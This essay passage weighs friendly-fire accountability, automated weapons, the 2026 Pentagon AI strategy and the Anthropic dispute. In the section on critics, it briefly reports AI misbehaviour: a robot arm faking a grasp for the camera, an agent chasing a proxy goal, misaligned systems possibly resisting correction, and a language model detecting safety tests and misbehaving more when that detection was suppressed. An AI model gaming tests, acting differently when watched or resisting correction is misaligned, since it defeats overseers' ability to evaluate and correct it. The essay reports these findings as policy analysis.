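The investigation spread responsibility widely. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives the causes as too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded American naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had himself failed to assess the accumulated risk, the sort of admission Brindel had wanted from his superiors.

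Hodges left the ship on 30 January 2025, less than six weeks after the incident. Air Force Times writes that he "was relieved", a term the Navy uses for routine handovers as well as dismissals. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) presents his departure as an ordinary handover after almost two years in command. Military.com's *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) reports that he had "finished out his tour", though it calls the ceremony at sea uncommon.

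The Navy announced that it had removed the Truman's captain because of "a loss of confidence in his ability to command" after the carrier collided with a merchant ship in February 2025. It gave no such reason for Hodges's departure, so that was probably not a sanction. He may still have received a penalty in private. The Navy says it took "appropriate accountability actions" over the incidents on the deployment, but it has not specified them all and it redacted the relevant parts of the Gettysburg investigation.

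Some of the pilots' reactions fit betrayal aversion better than the reactions of White's father do. Accounts of the ejection appeared on social media, and investigators attributed the leak to the aircrew's anger that nobody seemed to be held accountable or to be doing anything to prevent a repeat.

### Two losses in 2026

In March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran, a Kuwaiti F/A-18 apparently shot down three American F-15Es, according to early reporting in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. All six crew members survived. On 4 December, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after another American aircraft wrongly targeted it, according to Slayton (2026), *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. Its pilot also survived. Both shots reportedly came from crewed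 aircraft, so officials should judge an automatic defence against a baseline that includes these human errors.

Two days after the December loss, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). Whatever the reason for the change, it could work as one of Hood's presentational strategies, because the new term doesn't mention that the victims were on the same side.

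### How strong is the pattern?

The table leaves out the 2026 losses, which are too recent, and the F/A-18 shot down in 2003, because its disciplinary outcome is unclear.

| Case | Threat as the crew saw it | State of the defence | Decision | Deaths | Main finding | Known punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | A friendly Iraqi jet | Phalanx off, then in standby | Held fire | 37 of the crew | Weak leadership and an unready ship | Reprimands; captain and weapons officer left the Navy |
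| Hanit, 2006 | No missile threat | Barak off, Phalanx in standby | Left defences off | 4 of the crew | Threat ignored; captain not told that defences were off | Reprimands and restrictions on future posts |
| Vincennes, 1988 | An attacking fighter | Aegis supplied data; crew decided | Fired | 290 civilians | Crew misread data under stress | None |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | Computer classified; crew launched | Fired | 2 British airmen | Broad criteria, faulty identification, training | None |
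| Gettysburg, 2024 | Cruise missiles | Failing data systems; crew decided | Fired | None | Poor training, backup and cohesion | None made public for the captain |

If superiors had chosen at random which two of these five commanders to punish, they would have picked the two who held fire 1 time in 10, because there are ten possible pairs. The pattern is therefore weak evidence even before allowing for how the cases were chosen, and two other incidents weaken it further.

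Trainor mentions two exceptions to the Navy's strictness. In 1968, North Korea captured the American surveillance ship Pueblo without a fight and held its crew for 11 months. A board recommended a court-martial for the captain, but the Secretary of the Navy overruled it. In 1983, a bomb killed 241 American servicemen at the Marine barracks in Beirut. An investigation found that security had been lax, but the military did not hold the commander on the scene responsible. If these two cases count as losses to an enemy, superiors punished commanders in two of four such losses and in none of the three wrongful shootings. If two of the seven commanders were picked at random for punishment, both would come from the four losses about 29% of the time (6 of 21 pairs).

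### Other explanations

The cases of Brindel and Rogers differ in more than the type of mistake. The dead on the Stark were American sailors, while those on the airliner were mostly Iranian civilians. Only Rogers was in a battle, and the Stark's crew may have been more negligent. Two collisions help to test these explanations, because they involved no enemy and no shooting. One is the Truman's, and the other happened in 1969, when the destroyer Frank E. Evans collided with an Australian aircraft carrier and more than 70 American sailors died. According to Trainor, a junior officer caused the accident without telling the captain, but a court-martial still found the captain guilty of negligence.

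| Case | Own people killed? | In combat? | Fault on the commander's side? | Commander punished? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hanit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vincennes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patriot and Tornado | No, allies | Yes | No negligence found | No |
| Gettysburg | No | Yes | Yes | Not publicly |
| Pueblo | Yes, one | No | Yes, according to the board | No |
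| Beirut barracks | Yes | No, peacekeeping | Yes | No |
| Evans collision | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Truman collision | No | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the four explanations for why superiors punished some commanders and not others stands out. The explanation that they punish commanders who lose their own people fits six of the nine cases, as does the explanation that they punish mistakes made outside combat. The explanation that they punish wherever they find fault fits five. An explanation based on the type of mistake fits five of the seven cases to which it applies.

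The Gettysburg and the Truman are probably the best comparison, because both mistakes happened in the same group of ships within two months. The Navy publicly removed the Truman's captain after a collision that injured nobody, but not the Gettysburg's captain, whose crew destroyed a jet and nearly killed four airmen. American deaths can't explain the difference, because there were none in either case, and investigators called both incidents avoidable. One possible explanation is that the Gettysburg was in combat. Another is the Navy's tradition of treating collisions strictly, which Trainor also describes.

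The Hanit is the clearest exception to the combat explanation, since it was at war when the missile hit. But investigators found that naval leaders had not grasped that they were at war, and the ship's commander would have had little basis for citing the stress of battle if his crew was at dinner.

Negligence explains some of the harshness towards Brindel, especially since the Coontz had shown what a more alert crew would do. It explains the leniency towards the Vincennes less well. The ship's crew told the captain that a climbing airliner was an attacking fighter, and Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that the ship had been in Iranian waters when it fired. Trainor also suggests that the Navy becomes less predictable when an incident has political overtones. Punishing Rogers could have looked like a concession to Iran.

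Neither navy punished a captain simply for weighing the risks and choosing standby. The US Navy charged Brindel and Moncrief over the readiness of the whole ship, including weapons that needed a person to fire them, and the officer on the Hanit had acted without telling his captain. A captain who weighed the risks, recorded the reasons for choosing standby and kept the crew alert might have fared better than Brindel, even if the missile had still hit the ship.

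These cases show that militaries don't always punish a wrongful shot more severely than a failure to defend. They can't be used to estimate *r*, because famous disasters are not a representative sample. Captains who hold fire and turn out to be right rarely face an inquiry, and small mistakes on either side may never become public. Still, a captain choosing a gun's setting may well give more weight than a statistician would to what happened to Brindel and Rogers, and would find in it a reason to be ready to fire.

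These cases are less of a guide to what would happen if a gun fired automatically. On the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, and at the battery that hit the Tornado, people fired because they thought they were under attack. Superiors may find it easier to forgive a frightened crew than a captain who switched on automatic mode hours earlier and then watched it destroy an airliner.

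## When does fear of an enemy lead officials to discount failures of their own systems?

A captain who remembers Brindel and Rogers may conclude that it is safer to fire than to hesitate, and officials who set policy for a whole military can come to the same view. They might then give a death caused by their own system less weight than one caused by the enemy, which puts *r* in the blame-weight rule below 1. But officials who weigh every death equally can also favour automation under threat if they expect more attacks than before.

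Fear can also make people expect too many attacks. Soon after 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues asked 973 Americans to estimate their own chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year. The average answer was about one in five, which was far too high. Participants prompted to feel afraid saw more risk than those prompted to feel angry. A similarly frightened official would overestimate *E*, the deaths that automation prevents, without caring any less about the deaths it causes.

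### The January 2026 memo

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, argued for speed in an AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

Hegseth said AI companies' newest models should be in service within 30 days of public release. He told the department's AI office to measure and report each month how quickly seven priority projects put AI into use and complete each operational cycle. He also asked for measures of how much people use AI systems, how the systems affect missions and how objective their answers are. He asked for no measure of how often the systems make mistakes or how many people those mistakes harm.

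Abou-Elias and Hartung object in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that the department will judge success by the rate of adoption, not by reliability or performance. Their objection is a little unfair, because a measure of mission impact could reveal some failures. But Hegseth did not define mission impact, and a gun that stopped ten missiles and shot down one friendly jet might still score well.

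Hegseth's memo gives no evidence for its comparison, such as an estimate of the harm from delay, failure rates or past cases. His strategy also covers everything from chatbots for three million staff to AI agents that help carry out strikes. A chatbot's mistake may waste someone's afternoon, while a weapon's mistake may kill people, so the same comparison is unlikely to hold for both.

It is also unclear which risks he was accepting, because he did not define "alignment". CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, uses the word to mean that an AI system pursues the objectives its makers intended. In that sense, an imperfectly aligned gun might have learned to fire at the wrong things. The department's own AI lexicon defines alignment as how well a model represents human preferences or values, so a chatbot with unwelcome political opinions could also count as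 misaligned.

### What the comparison would need

The earlier worked example can show what evidence would support Hegseth's claim. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fleet makes 100 patrols a month with its guns in manual mode. Engineers could spend three months testing automatic mode before anyone uses it, which would cut the rate of wrongful shots from 1 in 500 patrols to 1 in 1,000. More people would die during the delay because crews would stop fewer missiles, but each later patrol would lead to 0.02 fewer deaths on average.

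| Chance of an attack on each patrol | Extra deaths during the three months | Months of use before the test has saved as many lives as it cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 12 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 | 36 | 18 |
| 1 in 20 | 228 | 114 |

At the lowest attack rate, the test is worth the delay for almost any gun that will stay in service. At the highest rate, it takes nine and a half years for the test to save as many lives as are lost during the delay, and a navy that weighed all deaths equally might reasonably skip it. The answer also depends on how much the test improves the gun and how long the gun will be in use. A navy might avoid much of the dilemma if it could test the gun at sea while crews kept it in manual mode.

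The claim changes what officials can expect to be blamed for, whether or not it is right. When Hegseth launched the strategy three days later, he said in *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX* that the department would treat barriers such as testing and evaluation as "operational risks", and that anyone who wanted to block progress could work somewhere else. He also said that failure should speed up learning. Officials can therefore expect trouble from superiors for holding up a system and some tolerance for fielding a faulty one. This lowers *r* even if the threat stays the same.

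It may be a useful correction where officials have been too cautious, as many of the German managers in the earlier survey admitted they had been. But Hegseth had no measure of failures in his own systems that he could use to judge whether the correction had gone too far.

The memo does not itself put any gun in automatic mode. It leaves in place the department's existing preference for human control, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). However, Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The directive on autonomous weapons is department policy, so the board might claim the power to waive parts of it.

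### Reasons to hurry

Hegseth argued that rival countries are already in a wartime arms race, that the fastest innovator will win, and that the Pentagon has become so afraid of failure that it never learns. He complained of weapons that arrive years late and cost ten times what they should. The Brennan Center, a policy institute critical of the military's rush to adopt AI, quotes a similar complaint from Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, who said that the West can no longer deter China because of excessive regulation and bureaucracy. Sankar may be right, but he has a commercial interest in faster buying because Palantir sells software to the military.

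The Navy has since given better evidence of a threat. In July 2026 it adopted the same trade-off between speed and alignment in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The acting navy secretary wrote in the foreword that American naval forces had defeated "hundreds of drones, cruise missiles, and ballistic missiles" from Iran and its proxies that year (quoted in DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy*, 2026).

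A fleet attacked that often has much more to gain from fast defences than one on the quiet patrols in the worked example. But the Navy's existing defences defeated these attacks. Estimating *E* would also require knowing how many attacks got through, or nearly did, and whether more automation would have stopped them.

One of the best historical arguments for speed is a failure that CNAS cites as a reliability problem. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) explained in 1992 that after the battery had run for about 100 hours, a small error in its clock had grown to about a third of a second, enough to make it search the wrong part of the sky for the missile. The Army had already written a correction, but it reached Dhahran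 the day after the attack.

The loss at Dhahran was caused by an enemy attack but also involved a fault in the defender's system. More thorough testing might have found the clock error before the war, and faster delivery of the fix would have corrected it in time. A system can therefore fail because its owners rushed the testing and then took too long to deliver a fix.

### What the critics object to

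Many of the critics want the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. CNAS calls the strategy's urgency "appropriate". Its objection is that alignment will matter more as AI systems improve, because misalignment differs from ordinary unreliability in several ways:

- Greater ability can make it worse. If a targeting system has learned to pick the wrong targets, a better version may only find more of them.
- It can stay hidden in tests. In one experiment, a robot arm that was supposed to learn to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping.
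- A misaligned system may keep working towards the wrong objective, and even resist correction, while an unreliable one makes scattered errors that people can fix.

War makes hidden faults more likely to surface because conditions change quickly and the enemy tries to cause confusion. CNAS describes an AI agent that learned to reach a coin always placed at the right-hand end of the course. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the right-hand end. Similarly, a gun that has learned to recognise missiles on a test range might be relying on something that merely coincided with missiles there.

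Some AI systems can also detect when they might be in a test. On certain safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from 2025, gave signs of this more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. It was more likely to misbehave when researchers suppressed this detection. A naval gun with fixed rules can't detect a test, so the finding applies more to the chatbots and agents in Hegseth's strategy than to today's automatic defences.

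CNAS concludes that the limit on military AI will increasingly be whether people can trust it. If so, neglecting alignment could slow adoption. Paul Scharre gives an example in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). After the Patriot's second attack on a friendly aircraft in 2003, the American military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion, so the system's failures deprived it of a defence against enemy missiles. Scharre thinks the Pentagon is right to focus on speed, but he blames the delays on bureaucracy, slow purchasing and resistance to change, and doubts that ethical worries have held AI back.

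The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another think tank, takes a similar position. In August 2026 it recommended that the Pentagon encourage staff to accept more operational risk, but modernise testing and oversight instead of eliminating them. It warned that careless use of autonomous systems for lethal decisions could discourage adoption.

Hegseth and these critics all think the Pentagon has been too slow, but they disagree about whether testing mainly causes delay or mainly helps produce weapons that soldiers will agree to use.

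### Missiles and 90 seconds

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, also centred on enemy losses and own-system failures. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose.

Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, first reported an exchange between Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In early December 2025, Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if its models could stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told him the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources familiar with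 the company's view said Anthropic had offered to make an exception for missile defence.

A Washington Post account, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, instead places the meeting in January and describes a hypothetical attack with a single intercontinental ballistic missile. A defence official summarised Amodei's answer as an offer to take a call and work something out. An Anthropic spokesperson told both outlets that this was "patently false". The company said every version of its proposed contract would have let the military use its models for missile defence.

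The 90 seconds come from Michael's later account. In March 2026, SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reported his remarks on a podcast, where he imagined having only that long to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said Anthropic had offered exceptions for this case and for drone swarms. He rejected relying on exceptions because he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. He also told Pirate Wires, a technology publication, that Anthropic had been open to automation in space-based missile defence.

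The different dates and missiles could mean there were two conversations, or that people remembered one differently. Nobody has published a recording, so outsiders can't tell whether Amodei ever suggested a phone call. But Michael and Anthropic agree that the company was willing to allow missile defence before the talks collapsed, so the missile scenario, though the most memorable argument, doesn't explain why they failed.

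Emails that a court released in the summer point to a more general disagreement. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael telling Amodei that "there is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive". Anthropic's exceptions depended on such a distinction, as does the exemption for ship and base defences in the Pentagon's own directive.

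### Two sides, two losses

Michael based his argument on what an enemy might do. Besides the missile, he described soldiers asleep on a base and asked who could object to a laser that shot down drones by itself. Amodei, who was mainly concerned with what the weapon itself might do, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the best AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American troops and civilians.

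Each also addressed the other loss. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable but that the Pentagon had not accepted. Michael said the military was developing procedures to allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. He considered an automatic response to the missile low-risk because it would take place in space, against "something that's trying to get you".

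That last phrase assumes that the system has identified its target correctly. The crew of the Vincennes and the Patriot battery that hit the Tornado also thought their target was trying to get them. Identification may well be easier in space, where there are no airliners, but an interceptor could still misidentify a rocket carrying a satellite as a missile.

Even so, the missile is an easy case. If a warhead is about to destroy a city and the interceptor endangers almost nobody, *E*/*S* is enormous, and even an official with a very high *r* would automate. The two men apparently agreed about the missile, but they could still weigh losses very differently. Better tests would be a drone swarm over a city, where falling debris and missed shots could kill residents, or a laser at a base that shares its airspace with a civilian airport.

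Neither man was neutral. The Next Web reported that financial disclosures show Michael had held stock in xAI, a rival of Anthropic. Amodei runs Anthropic, whose reputation would suffer if Claude helped to kill the wrong people but would gain little if Claude helped to stop a missile. Neither man published figures for how often an AI-controlled weapon would err. Amodei was judging the models of February 2026, and several stronger ones have appeared since, so his judgement would need fresh tests to support it now.

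### An unpredictable supplier

After the talks failed, the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company in August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record of reasons "slim".

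A separate case had the opposite outcome. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under a different law, reasoning that balancing the risks of new technology is the secretary's job (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The government's arguments in court seem inconsistent with Hegseth's January memo, which ranked imperfect alignment below the risk of delay. Government lawyers later argued that AI models are so large and opaque that the department can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Two of the appeals judges also brought up the model's unpredictability, and one called it "a fundamental black box," as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical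 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because the government was partly worried that Anthropic might interfere on purpose. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon along these lines, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. If commanders had to wait for a company's permission during an attack, the delay could itself let the enemy inflict losses. Anthropic replied in a court filing that it has no "kill switch" and cannot see or control its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

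Every large AI model is opaque, including those of the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms. Officials seem to have treated this opacity as a more serious weakness in a supplier they distrusted than in their own programme.

### When the enemy takes the blame for a defender's missile

Officials may also discount an own-system failure because they can charge it to the enemy. Two incidents in Poland show how this works.

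On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile landed in the Polish village of Przewodów and killed two men. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said it was Russian. By the next day, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, and Poland's president both thought the missile had probably come from Ukraine's air defences. But Stoltenberg said that this was not Ukraine's fault and that Russia bore "ultimate responsibility", because it had started the war and launched that day's attack. In 2023, the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that Polish investigators had concluded that the missile was Ukrainian.

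On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and Polish and allied jets shot some of them down. The roof of a house in the village of Wyryki was also wrecked, though nobody was hurt. A week later, Rzeczpospolita reported that a missile from a Polish F-16 had hit the house after its guidance failed. The prime minister, Donald Tusk, responded that Russia bore all responsibility for the damage because it was behind the "drone provocation". The minister in charge of Poland's special services then said that everything indicated a missile from a Polish aircraft had hit the house.

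These incidents are evidence about how officials attribute failures, but not about how they decide whether to automate. A Ukrainian crew and a Polish pilot launched the missiles, and neither government had to decide afterwards whether to let a machine fire by itself. Officials could still expect to use the same argument about an automatic gun.

Blaming Russia is partly fair, since nobody would have fired if it had not attacked. But that is true of careless defensive shots as well as careful ones, so it does not show whether a better missile or a different angle of fire would have saved the two men at Przewodów. If the discussion ends with blaming Russia, the defender may not fix the fault.

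Shifting blame to the enemy could also change decisions in advance. In the quiet year in the earlier example, a death from the gun brought three times as much blame as a death from a missile, so *r* was 3. If officials could persuade people to assign two-thirds of the blame for the gun's victims to the enemy, *r* would fall to 1, and blame would no longer distort the decision. But if *r* was already 1, it would fall to one third, as low as it was after the warning in that example.

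The argument applies only when an enemy is visibly attacking. A navy whose gun destroyed an airliner when no one was attacking would find it hard to blame anyone else. Blaming the enemy therefore favours automation most during an attack, when some governments also gain public support. Even then, it does not prevent all criticism of the government. After the report about Wyryki, Poland's government could blame Russia for the damage, but the new president's office still complained that the government had not told him what had happened.

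### Landmines in 1991 and 2025

An anti-personnel mine is one of the simplest automatic weapons. Once laid, it explodes when anyone steps on it or comes close. Militaries have sometimes avoided mines because of the danger to their own side, and sometimes started using them again because of the threat from an enemy.

The General Accounting Office found in *Information on U.S. Use of Land Mines in the Persian Gulf War* (2002) that some American commanders in 1991 were reluctant to use mines because they feared killing their own troops and slowing their own advance. American forces still laid about 118,000, all designed to self-destruct after a set time. The military services had no evidence that these mines had killed or injured any enemy soldiers, or even limited their movements. The services attributed 81 of 1,364 American casualties to landmines, and none of the 81 to a mine known to be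 American.

The commanders had a good reason for caution unrelated to bias, though their fear of their own mines might look exaggerated because the mines are not known to have harmed any American. Their army was about to advance across the same ground, and mines are most useful to an army that holds its position and waits for the enemy. For an advancing force, *E* was small and *S* could have been large. Fear of slowing the advance was also partly a concern about the enemy, because soldiers stuck behind their own minefield are easier to attack.

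The second tendency appeared after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced in 2025 that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said they were leaving because military threats to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly.

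These countries would be defending their own territory against a larger army, the situation in which mines are most likely to help. Leaving the treaty doesn't oblige them to lay any. A government can keep mines in storage and decide later, much as a captain can keep a gun on standby, though a sudden attack would leave little time to decide carefully. Someone who gave equal weight to deaths caused by the enemy and deaths caused by their own side's systems could therefore have supported the withdrawals.

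Norway also borders Russia but chose to stay in the treaty, which shows that a threat from Russia doesn't by itself settle whether to leave. Norway had less to gain from mines than its neighbours because its border with Russia is short and remote, and more to lose in reputation because it hosted the negotiations that produced the treaty. The different choices therefore don't prove that either Norway or its neighbours judged wrongly.

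With minefields, officials have another reason to discount failures of their own systems, because many people step on mines years after the fighting has moved on. The Landmine Monitor, a research project linked to the campaign against mines, found that civilians made up 84% of the casualties recorded in 2023 whose status was known. A minister who orders a minefield will probably have left office before the later victims are hurt, while an invasion that the mines might have stopped would be an immediate disaster for the minister. This difference in timing favours laying mines even if the minister isn't particularly afraid.

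### A bias or a better estimate?

A move towards automation after an attack doesn't by itself show bias. In the first version of the worked example, an attack on 1 patrol in 200 gives an *E*/*S* of 2, and an official with an *r* of 3 keeps the gun in manual. If attacks become twice as common, *E*/*S* rises to 4 and the same official switches to automatic, even though the official's weights haven't changed and still favour standby more than they should.

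To identify the reason for a change, a researcher could look at several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | The threat has grown | Fear exaggerates the threat | Own-system deaths count for less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks, compared with the official's written forecast | About as many | Fewer | About as many |
| Response to news that the gun hits more bystanders than expected | Less willing to use it | Less willing to use it | Little change |
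| Response to a cheap way of preventing wrongful shots | Adopts it | Adopts it | Shows little interest |

Forecasts are useful only if officials write them down before they decide, because afterwards they will be tempted to remember whatever justifies the decision. Even then, attacks are often too rare to test a forecast quickly. If an official correctly forecasts an attack on 1 patrol in 100, there is still about a 13% chance of no attack in 200 patrols. If the true rate is half the forecast, the chance is about 37%. So 200 patrols without an attack would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

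How officials respond to a safety measure that takes little time or money is probably better evidence of whether they discount their own systems' failures than how they respond to a long delay. A growing threat is a good reason to reject a long delay, as in the table about testing, but not to reject a fence around a minefield or a working radio link that shows where friendly aircraft are. Such measures save the same number of people from being harmed by mistake however often the enemy attacks. An official who ignores them because "we are at war" is giving those people less weight.

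By this standard, the Pentagon shows some signs of having discounted failures of its own systems. Hegseth listed testing among the barriers to progress and set up measures of speed but none of errors. Earlier, in May 2025, he had ordered the office that oversees operational testing of weapons to cut its staff by about half. He said the cuts would remove duplicated work, and the military services still test their own weapons. If the remaining testers found as many faults as before, the cuts would show thrift rather than a lack of concern. Outsiders would need to know how many faults testers found before and after the cuts to judge this.

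To separate the explanations more cleanly, researchers could give military officers a fixed chance of attack and a fixed rate of wrongful shots, and vary only how frightening the enemy sounds. If the officers chose automatic mode more often against the frightening enemy, the reason couldn't be a better estimate of the threat. The Prague researchers mentioned earlier found that the type of enemy made no significant difference to public support for autonomous weapons, but their participants had no ship to defend. Researchers should also tell a random subset of the officers that a missile has just hit another ship in the fleet, since a recent loss can make doing nothing feel worse even when the odds are the same.

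## Is it a mistake to judge the two losses differently?

A perfect experiment could show that officers weigh the two kinds of death unequally, but not that they are wrong to do so. Under the blame-weight rule, an *r* of 1 counts as neutral because it leads to the fewest deaths. But many philosophers think that killing someone is harder to justify than failing to save someone. If they are right, an official who will automate only if the gun saves several people for each one it kills may be following a moral principle rather than showing a bias.

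### Can a government fail to act?

A well-known argument for holding governments to a single standard comes from a debate about the death penalty. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, the law professors Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) begin with a study which estimated that each execution in the United States prevents about 18 murders. Other researchers strongly dispute such findings, and Sunstein and Vermeule ask readers only to suppose that the findings are correct. In that case, they argue, a state that refuses to execute murderers has chosen a policy under which more innocent people die, and it can't excuse itself by saying that it merely failed to act.

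Their main reason is that a government always has some policy in force. They imagine two packages of measures against murder, identical except that one includes the death penalty. Officials have to pick one, and keeping the existing package is as much a choice as replacing it. A navy likewise has to issue its guns set to some mode, either standby or automatic, so leaving them on standby is also a policy.

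Sunstein and Vermeule also consider why the distinction between acts and omissions might make sense for private people. Those who harm others usually show a worse character than those who fail to help, and a general duty to help would leave people little freedom to run their own lives. Both reasons are weak excuses for a minister who fails to act, because a minister's character has little bearing on whether a policy is good, and asking officials to protect the public doesn't take away their liberty.

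In *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, Lee (2011) objects that this reasoning leads to an implausible conclusion. Lee cites a study that attributed 12,545 road deaths between 1995 and 2005 to the repeal of federal speed limits in the United States. If governments can't merely allow deaths, the federal government seems to have killed all those people. However, a government can have a duty to take such deaths into account when it sets a speed limit, even if it doesn't kill the people who die. That duty is enough for the argument about guns.

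### Counting every casualty

The US military faces a similar trade-off over friendly fire, which caused 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), written for Congress, concluded that trying to eliminate friendly fire would be unrealistic and probably counterproductive. It warned that if rules of engagement are too restrictive, "casualties inflicted by the enemy increase more than friendly fire losses are reduced."

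A graph in the report illustrates how losses to friendly fire fall and losses to the enemy rise as precautions become stricter, so total losses are lowest at an intermediate level of precaution. The invented figures below show how *r* affects the level at which an official stops.

| Rules for firing | Own-system deaths per 1,000 patrols | Enemy-inflicted deaths | Total | Weighted total if *r* = 3 | Weighted total if *r* = 1/3 |
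|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 50 | 20 | 70 | 170 | **37** |
| Moderate | 30 | 30 | **60** | 120 | 40 |
| Strict | 15 | 55 | 70 | **100** | 60 |
| Very strict | 5 | 100 | 105 | 115 | 102 |

An official who counts every death equally chooses the moderate rules. One with an *r* of 3 chooses strict rules, and one with an *r* of 1/3 chooses loose rules. Either of these leads to ten more deaths per 1,000 patrols than the moderate rules.

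However, *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of the same Office of Technology Assessment report, says that losses to friendly fire will always do more political and psychological harm than losses to the enemy. Soldiers may become too cautious afterwards, and allies may quarrel. The analysts found no battle in which a friendly-fire mistake had clearly reversed the outcome, but some military experts thought the damage to the survivors' morale could matter more than the direct losses.

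### Doing harm and allowing it

Lee agrees that the distinction between acts and omissions doesn't work for governments, but thinks Sunstein and Vermeule criticised the wrong distinction. Many philosophers care instead about the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives examples where the two distinctions don't match. An actor who stays at home spoils a performance by doing nothing. A donor who phones a lawyer to cancel payments to a starving child does something, but many would say the donor only allows the child to die.

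The British philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by looking at the sequence of events that leads to the harm. People do harm if they start the sequence or keep it going. They allow harm if they fail to stop the sequence or if they remove something that would have stopped it. She argued that people usually have a stronger right not to be interfered with than to be helped. On this view, a gun that destroys an airliner starts a new sequence, while a missile that gets through completes one that the enemy started.

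The American philosopher Warren Quinn offered a reason why the right not to be killed is stronger than the right to be saved. If others could kill a person whenever they stood to gain more than that person would lose, the person's body would in effect belong to the community. Airline passengers could similarly argue that their lives are not the navy's to sacrifice to protect its sailors.

Quinn also thought that people can do harm by doing nothing. Suppose you are on a train, hurrying to save drowning people, when you see someone tied to the track, and you decide not to stop the train although you could. Quinn held that you kill the person on the track, because the train is acting as your agent. A captain who leaves a gun in automatic mode to protect the ship is in a similar position, although the captain doesn't know that an airliner is in danger. If the gun shoots down an airliner, the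 captain has done harm, even if somebody else switched it to that mode.

Critics doubt that the distinction between doing harm and allowing it matters in itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin with one who plans to do so, finds the boy already drowning and watches him die. The second man seems just as bad. Quinn answered that the distinction affects how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad the act is without a justification. An inquiry that followed Quinn could demand stronger reasons from a captain who automated than from one who didn't, but blame them equally if neither had a justification.

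The distinction is also weaker for someone with a duty to protect. Lee imagines a prison guard who offers to free five children if a woman called Sophie kills another prisoner. Killing the prisoner may be wrong if the children are strangers, but that is less obvious if they are her own. A navy owes its sailors protection too, so it can't treat their deaths like those of strangers. But the duty has limits, and a father may not kill a stranger to provide organs for his five dying children.

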